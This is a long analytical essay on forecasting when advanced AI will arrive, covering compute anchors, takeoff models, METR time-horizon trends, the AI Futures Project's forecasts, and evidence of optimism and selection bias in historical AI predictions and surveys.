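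The anchors are partly testable. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, a factor of 243, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms. This exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet economic growth has not jumped to 30%, so at least the lower half of that anchor's range was too low. If effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, it will pass 10³² operations in about 2028 and 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2030.

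Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest neural network anchor ruled out too, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This does not follow, because Cotra's horizon was the length of the examples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can finish, and nobody has yet trained a model with anything near 10³² effective operations.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra assumed growth rates that did not depend on AI's own progress. Tom Davidson, who had estimated base rates for AGI in 2021, dropped this assumption in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Like Cotra, he assumed that abilities grow with effective compute, but in his model AI takes over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms before it can do everything.

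Suppose, as a simplified example, that researchers spend equal time on 100 tasks and AI takes over 20 of them, using no time or computing power. The researchers can finish the remaining 80 in 80% of the time, so research becomes 1.25 times as fast. When AI does 90 tasks, research is ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when few tasks still need people. Davidson's model predicts a smaller speedup than this, because running AI researchers takes computing power and some bottlenecks remain. It also includes investors, who spend more as AI becomes more useful.

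Davidson measured how far AI had to go by the share of cognitive work it could do, weighting each task by its economic value. Going from 1% to 20% would take 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% would take another 10,000 times more. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.3 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 11 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that in Davidson's model that increase takes about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. His best-guess settings gave full automation in about 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Epoch AI's later model, GATE, follows the same approach.

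Crox's 2025 update changed two of Davidson's inputs. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also used the AI of the day to estimate how much computation full automation would need. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective operations, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's scale that is about 0.6 orders of magnitude past the 1% mark, which leaves 5.4 of the six orders to go:

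10²⁷ × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10³²

Crox's published figure is 2 × 10³², far below Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and combining it with the other change moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth as training runs become too expensive, he gave a range of 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

The 2.5% is the weak point, and Crox admits it is hard to support with evidence. His requirement now depends on how much of a researcher's job AI could do in 2024 and on Davidson's guess about how much harder the rest of the job is, rather than on the brain.

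## Evaluators and scenario writers: extending trends in what AI can do

Cotra, Davidson and Crox extended trends in computing, then had to guess how much computing a transformative system would need. The newest method is to measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend in those measurements instead. Most of the measurements come from METR, an evaluation organization. The best-known forecasts based on them come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios.

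### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by timing people as they do tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined two existing collections of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with 66 new, shorter ones. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.) Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

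An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because when t = H the right side is zero and p is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points give b ≈ 0.56, which fixes the rest of the curve:

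| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% chance of success also doesn't mean the AI has even odds on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

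### The trend and the doubts about it

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the trend and predicted that in under five years AI agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The date depends a lot on whether the older or the more recent rate continues:

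| 50% horizon, starting from o3 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | November 2027 | October 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | Early 2029 | June 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2031 | August 2028 |

The faster rate has fitted better so far. For February 2026 it gives about ten hours and the slower rate gives about five, while METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports that she guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she thought her software forecasts looked much too conservative.

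She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models could already do nearly everything in its collection. Since May, METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

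Testing AI on longer tasks still leaves doubt about whether the tasks are typical of real work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office staff, a reading METR rejects. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. They can also be done by someone new to the project, so a two-hour task takes a new hire two hours and probably takes an experienced employee less. AI does worse on messier tasks, and its success rate drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

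*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one of two reanalyses of the statistics, allowed for errors in the measured times people took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, since a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide all of them by 2.3. Forecasters can tolerate that, because with a doubling time of four months it moves the date by only five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be a worse problem because it would distort the doubling time too.

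Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons were in the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be due more to the scale than to improvement in the models. However, growth has stayed fast since then.

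### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its first major milestone is a superhuman coder, and one way the team dated it was to extend the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon was long enough. They gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before. That is reasonable up to a point, because later doublings may require little new ability. Somebody who can manage a two-year project, for example, can probably manage a four-year one.

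The trouble is how much this assumption does on its own. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time:

| Increase in the horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 40 months | 26 months |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The curve becomes infinite on a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's 1985 calculation. A thousandfold error in today's horizon, or in the horizon a superhuman coder needs, shifts the forecast by only nine months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, which seven years of data can hardly test.

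In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the accelerating curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, although GPT-5 had so far managed 25 minutes. The curve did prove too steep, since the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline estimate, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, recalls that their model gave December 2028, which is later than the scenario's title suggests. His own median was 2030, because he assumed the model contained undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right than the model's date.

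### Replacing the time horizon with coding uplift

Around the start of 2026, the group released a new model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's own contribution to research. At first, it used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

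Forecasters still had to choose the horizon that counts as success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3). Together with new data and a faster growth rate, it moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project was listing the choice of horizon among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubted that any finite horizon was right.

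The August update therefore gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the model extrapolates the amount above 1. If u is the uplift today, and (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, the time until uplift reaches 20 is

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift was 2. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. With different inputs, the same calculation gives:

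| Uplift now | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |

The target matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The uncertainty is now mainly in the present uplift and its growth rate, which should be easier to observe.

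They are also hard to observe in practice. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with one from April 2026. That implies a doubling time of about two months, which the AI Futures Project lengthened to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually strong for its date. But the 1.25 is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

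A survey that METR (2026) published in May points to slower growth. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The gain (the amount above 1) doubled about every seven months in the first year, but on their forecast the next doubling would take 20 months, so they did not expect steady exponential growth. These figures measure value, and METR expects people to report larger gains in speed.

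The AI Futures Project was encouraged that extrapolations of uplift, time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. The agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs to all three with their earlier forecasts in mind, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift numbers.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

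In all these models, AI accelerates its own development, and direct evidence about this first appeared in autumn 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

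Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can do little to check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The result is also limited to well-specified tasks, where models do best.

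The data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI suggest shorter time horizons and slower growth. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmark scores that the best model in September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. His central estimate for work inside OpenAI was only about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google was about nine minutes. The benchmark-based figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

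Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate how much real work AI can do alone, but the 80% figure exaggerates the gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks people give an agent are impossible or too vague for anyone to finish, no agent can succeed on 80% of them, however short the tasks are.

The evidence for a large acceleration comes only from Anthropic. The data from OpenAI and Google show how long a task AI can finish alone, but not how much this speeds up research. Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies, or its benchmark scores may have accelerated more than its models' usefulness.

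### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.) Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

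They now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
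| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

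The February date deserves the least trust. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the filter discards more than 96% of the simulations, so the forecast depends on the fewer than 4% that remain, from a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why it failed, and adding an estimate of the speed-up in May 2026 already makes the predictions later. The other methods avoid that problem, but most of them still depend on data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration there is closer to 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, much of the reason for the revision disappears.

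All these dates assume that no company or government substantially and deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some explicitly assumed there would be none. The authors want a deliberate slowdown and call it urgent.

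## Was early optimism a trait of the profession or of those who spoke in public?

People who distrust forecasts as early as the AI Futures Project's often point out that AI researchers have promised human-level machines before. Simon's and Minsky's missed dates support this argument only if the two founders were typical of their colleagues. Most researchers may have been more cautious and been forgotten because people rarely quote cautious forecasts. A reader of a review of famous AI predictions raised this objection in *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, arguing that experts who made careful claims in the 1960s would probably never have become widely known. Another participant agreed that the point was valid but replied that overconfidence is almost universal and seems to show up in conference polls too. Settling the question requires a larger set of forecasts than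 the few that people usually quote.

### The MIRI collection

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed them in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012).

Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the middle of any range, and if someone gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. Some of these decisions were hard, since "within thirty years" could mean a date 30 years away or a range whose middle is 15 years away.

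Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. They most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, a range given in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had much the same mix of short and long timelines as the rest.

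This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI get no such feedback. If Armstrong and Sotala were right, AI researchers were guessing in the same way as journalists and novelists, and early optimism had little to do with the profession.

### The spreadsheet error

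Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. It appeared 62 times, the same as the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, which suggests that they counted only the people with that entry as experts.

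"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. According to AI Impacts, the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article, and the non-experts included the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were in both groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people.

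Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He had coded the data, and the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding of what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He still thought AI experts were poor at predicting timelines, because they disagreed, many of their past predictions had failed, and the psychological research gave no reason to expect better.

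The disagreement is good evidence that individual forecasts are inaccurate, since if two people name dates 50 years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. But it doesn't show that forecasts lean early.

The similarity between failed predictions and all predictions is much weaker evidence, for a reason unrelated to the spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the problem with a scenario like this. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and AI has still not arrived at the end of 2010.

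| Years ahead | All predictions | Predictions that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |

Predictions of distant dates take longer to fail, so the predictions that have already failed should have shorter horizons than the full set, even if forecasters' habits never change. In the MIRI collection the two groups had similar horizons, which suggests that later forecasters differed from earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala inferred the opposite, that recent forecasts probably shared the old errors. In a direct comparison, predictions from before and after 2000 were similar, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another.

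### Always twenty years away

The predictions cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 (36%) in that range. The faulty column does not affect this count, which is the same however the people are divided. In 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still reported that forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, but warned that the data were limited.

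The data are too limited to show that the pattern held in every period, since nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range and few came from the early decades. After Grace found the error, Armstrong reclassified the predictions by each forecaster's actual field. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists' predictions, 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. If forecasters tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, the tendency is strongest among AGI enthusiasts rather than common to the whole profession.

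Giving the same wait every time can be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median about 23 years ahead, because 0.97²³ ≈ 0.5. They can repeat that answer for decades without contradicting themselves, but only if they believe that nothing they saw in the meantime was informative.

### Dating AI within one's own lifetime

Forecasters may also predict early dates because they hope AI will save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to this law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive around the latest date they could still be alive to benefit from it.

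Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted year with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the two years reportedly matched for every person, but nobody kept the data. Kevin Kelly's small search supported only the weaker claim that many people expect such events within their lifetimes. That is unremarkable, since a date twenty or thirty years away falls within most adults' expected lifetimes, whatever their reason for choosing it.

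If the stronger claim were true and everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in ten. Age and predicted wait would have a correlation close to −1. In the MIRI collection the correlation is −0.017, so age explains practically none of the variation. Armstrong and Sotala used a different test on 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

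### Who is in the collection

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Grace's group cleaned the collection, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. They removed duplicates, survey results that the collection had treated as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. They also removed some entries that would have biased the dates. Several of these came from a group of people who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collection had recorded only the "within 70 years" answers.

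For each remaining statement they noted the earliest year by which it implied that AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The two extremes are based on only 12 predictions. Grace suspected that her collaborator, who sorted the people quickly, was more inclined to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is better supported, since about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

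The median of the whole collection therefore depends heavily on who is in it, and its members came from a few narrow circles. Muehlhauser attributes five of the 65 forecasts to the earliest AI scientists and 18 to the futurists who gathered in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's subjects were a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but one person chose them all. Together these groups supplied 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71%. (Muehlhauser counts 29 "other" forecasts, but only 19 are left.)

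### How unbiased guesses produce an early average

AGI researchers could give earlier dates than everyone else even if none of them reasoned badly. Suppose human-level AI is 40 years away, and nine equally well-informed people guess how long it will take. Only the four most hopeful think the field is worth a career, and only two of those have a date exciting enough to publish.

| Whose guesses | Years until human-level AI | Average |
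|---|---|---|
| All nine people | 10, 20, 25, 35, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70 | 40 |
| The four who enter the field | 10, 20, 25, 35 | 22.5 |
| The two who publish | 10, 20 | 15 |

The nine guesses are right on average, but someone who reads only the published ones will expect AI 25 years too early. The drop from 40 to 22.5 years comes from the profession's bias, and the drop from 22.5 to 15 comes from the bias of those who speak in public. Surveying everyone in the field would remove the second bias but not the first.

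AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the first kind of bias is probably real and could amount to decades. It treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the bias, because superior knowledge might explain part of them. The limit is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more for AI researchers compared with outsiders.

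The second kind of bias has several causes. People tend to publish opinions that will surprise others, and they worry more about events that seem close. Some late dates also go unrecorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Someone collecting predictions from these books would find five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median author expects AI around 2050.

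AI Impacts estimated this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. For example, the AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, while the median for public statements by AI researchers was 2051. About half the surveys gave later dates than comparable statements and the rest gave similar ones, so the bias is probably no more than about a decade.

Surveys also have a selection problem. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who agree to answer questions about AGI probably already think it is worth worrying about, and Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this problem in their own survey. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit it, but it may well affect older surveys.

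### Whether insiders know more

AGI researchers might also give earlier dates because they are right. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that they may be close enough to the work to see progress before others hear of it. Other AI researchers would then know less about this progress, and the public least of all, which would produce the same order of medians. A third possibility is that people underestimate how long their own projects will take. Grace considered how each explanation would affect the spread of dates and found that they all fit the data about equally well.

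The psychological research is some evidence against the idea that AGI researchers knew more, since in the 2000s they had received no more feedback on their dates than anyone else. Grace also found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect. Both medians, 2033 and 2051, are still in the future, and even if human-level AI arrives in 2033, that alone will not show that the AGI researchers knew more. In the nine-person example, if AI had arrived after 15 years, the two people who published would have looked like the experts, although they knew no more than the other seven.

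Forecasts made before 1980 are easier to judge. The founders were as close to the work as anyone, yet they gave dates that were decades too early. Any inside knowledge they had did not make their dates more accurate.

### The profession before 1980

The cleaned collection has six predictions from before 1980. All of them put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the probability of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The people who made public predictions in those decades were therefore probably more optimistic than their successors. This calculation overstates the evidence, though, because it assumes the six opinions were independent. Five of the predictions apparently came from the earliest AI scientists, and Minsky,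 one of those scientists, wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism.

Michie's 1972 poll covered about ten times as many people, and its median answer was 50 years. The original MIRI collection counted the whole poll as a single prediction. If half of the 32% who chose 50 years would have said less than 30 given the option, then together with the 27% who chose 20 years or less, 43% of the respondents expected AI within 30 years. The chance that six people picked at random would all do so is 0.43⁶, or about 0.6%, so the six public forecasters were clearly not a random sample of the people Michie polled.

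The difference may have causes other than who chose to speak. Most of the public predictions date from before 1971, so the profession may have been just as optimistic in 1960 and then learned from its failures. Michie's respondents also included people who worked close to machine intelligence rather than in it, and they may have been more skeptical. But *Making AI Inevitable* suggests that surveys attract people who take AI seriously. If Michie's poll did, the profession's real median was even later than 50 years.

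Nobody is known to have polled AI researchers in the 1950s or 1960s, so the evidence for those years is mostly recollection. It suggests that the optimism went beyond one or two famous speakers. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the current version of Muehlhauser's study, cites a report that McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth meeting had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser also quotes Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, which says older researchers gradually realized in the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality". But the vast majority of early AI publications, Muehlhauser notes, contain no forecast of how fast the field would advance. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

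By 1972, the profession was much less wrong than its best-known members. The median date that Michie's respondents gave for adult human intelligence was 2022, which is four years too early so far if the standard is HLMI. Simon's date of 1980 for machines that could do any work a person can do is already 46 years too early. The reply about conference polls was partly right, since 59% of Michie's respondents gave dates that have now passed. But the evidence for a large bias before 1980 comes from a handful of public forecasters, and it could describe the whole profession only before 1972, when nobody surveyed the others.

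## Which communities have been wrong since 2016, and in which direction

Early forecasters mostly expected machines to do things decades before they did. Since 2016, the largest errors have been predictions that were too late. AI researchers and professional forecasters greatly overestimated how long AI would take to win mathematics competitions and solve famous problems. Company leaders kept predicting dates that were too early, mostly for machines that have to work on roads or in hospitals.

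Most forecasts of human-level AI made since 2016 are still open, so a fair comparison has to use forecasts about particular tasks and quantities.

### The 2016 survey, task by task

The longest list comes from the first of the large surveys of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In it, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower tasks, with at least 24 answering on each task. The dates below, counted from mid-2016, are the years by which the combined answers gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task. A positive error means the forecast was too late.

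| Task | Even-odds date | First done | Signed error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | −4 or worse |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | +1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | −1 or worse |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | −1 or worse |
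| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | +2 |
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 | +3 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, disputed | +5 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | +3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 | +25 |

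The three entries for February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 tasks. He judged that AI had done ten of them, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their average squared error was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The error rose to about 0.27 when he made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter, so in early 2023 the researchers had no visible systematic error in either direction.

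In Levermore's table, the errors differ by type of task. Eight tasks had reached their even-odds dates by his cut-off, and AI had done four of them. The other four were *StarCraft II*, *Angry Birds*, laundry, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. AI had also done six tasks before their even-odds dates, five of which involved language or code. The researchers had expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language models, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

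Errors of a few years depend on the wording of the question and on who does the scoring. Levermore used only the answers from people who received fixed probabilities and named years. On that wording the history essay was due in 2023, so the error disappears. *Atari early* counts the Atari task as done, since in 2020 a DeepMind program beat the human baseline on the 57 games that researchers normally use, but Levermore marked it as not done. The *Angry Birds* miss may reflect a lack of interest. The survey asked when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to, and few laboratories had a reason to try. (The organizers of an annual *Angry Birds* contest for AI did cite the forecast as pressure to do better.)

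In the survey, researchers estimated when a program would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played. This is harder than what DeepMind's AlphaGo had done in March 2016, before the survey opened, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million. The researchers' combined answers gave 2034, which could still prove right. Answers to the wording that Levermore scored gave a date around the end of 2024, and no laboratory has announced such a program.

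The Putnam forecast was wrong however the question is worded. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. Researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had expected this much sooner than earlier respondents did. They gave at least even odds that AI would manage it by 2033, so their forecast was at most eight years too late. They also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could, without further human help, build a payment-processing website from scratch or download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents could do both by early 2026, so those forecasts were up to two years too late.

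The same survey's Millennium Prize question strictly required AI to solve a problem without further human input. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution fits this better than the Riemann proof, on which a mathematician worked with Claude. Both date from 2026, so the error is +24 years whichever is counted.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023), they made individual forecasts and refined them in teams, in four stages over four months. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

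The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. On AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
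| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
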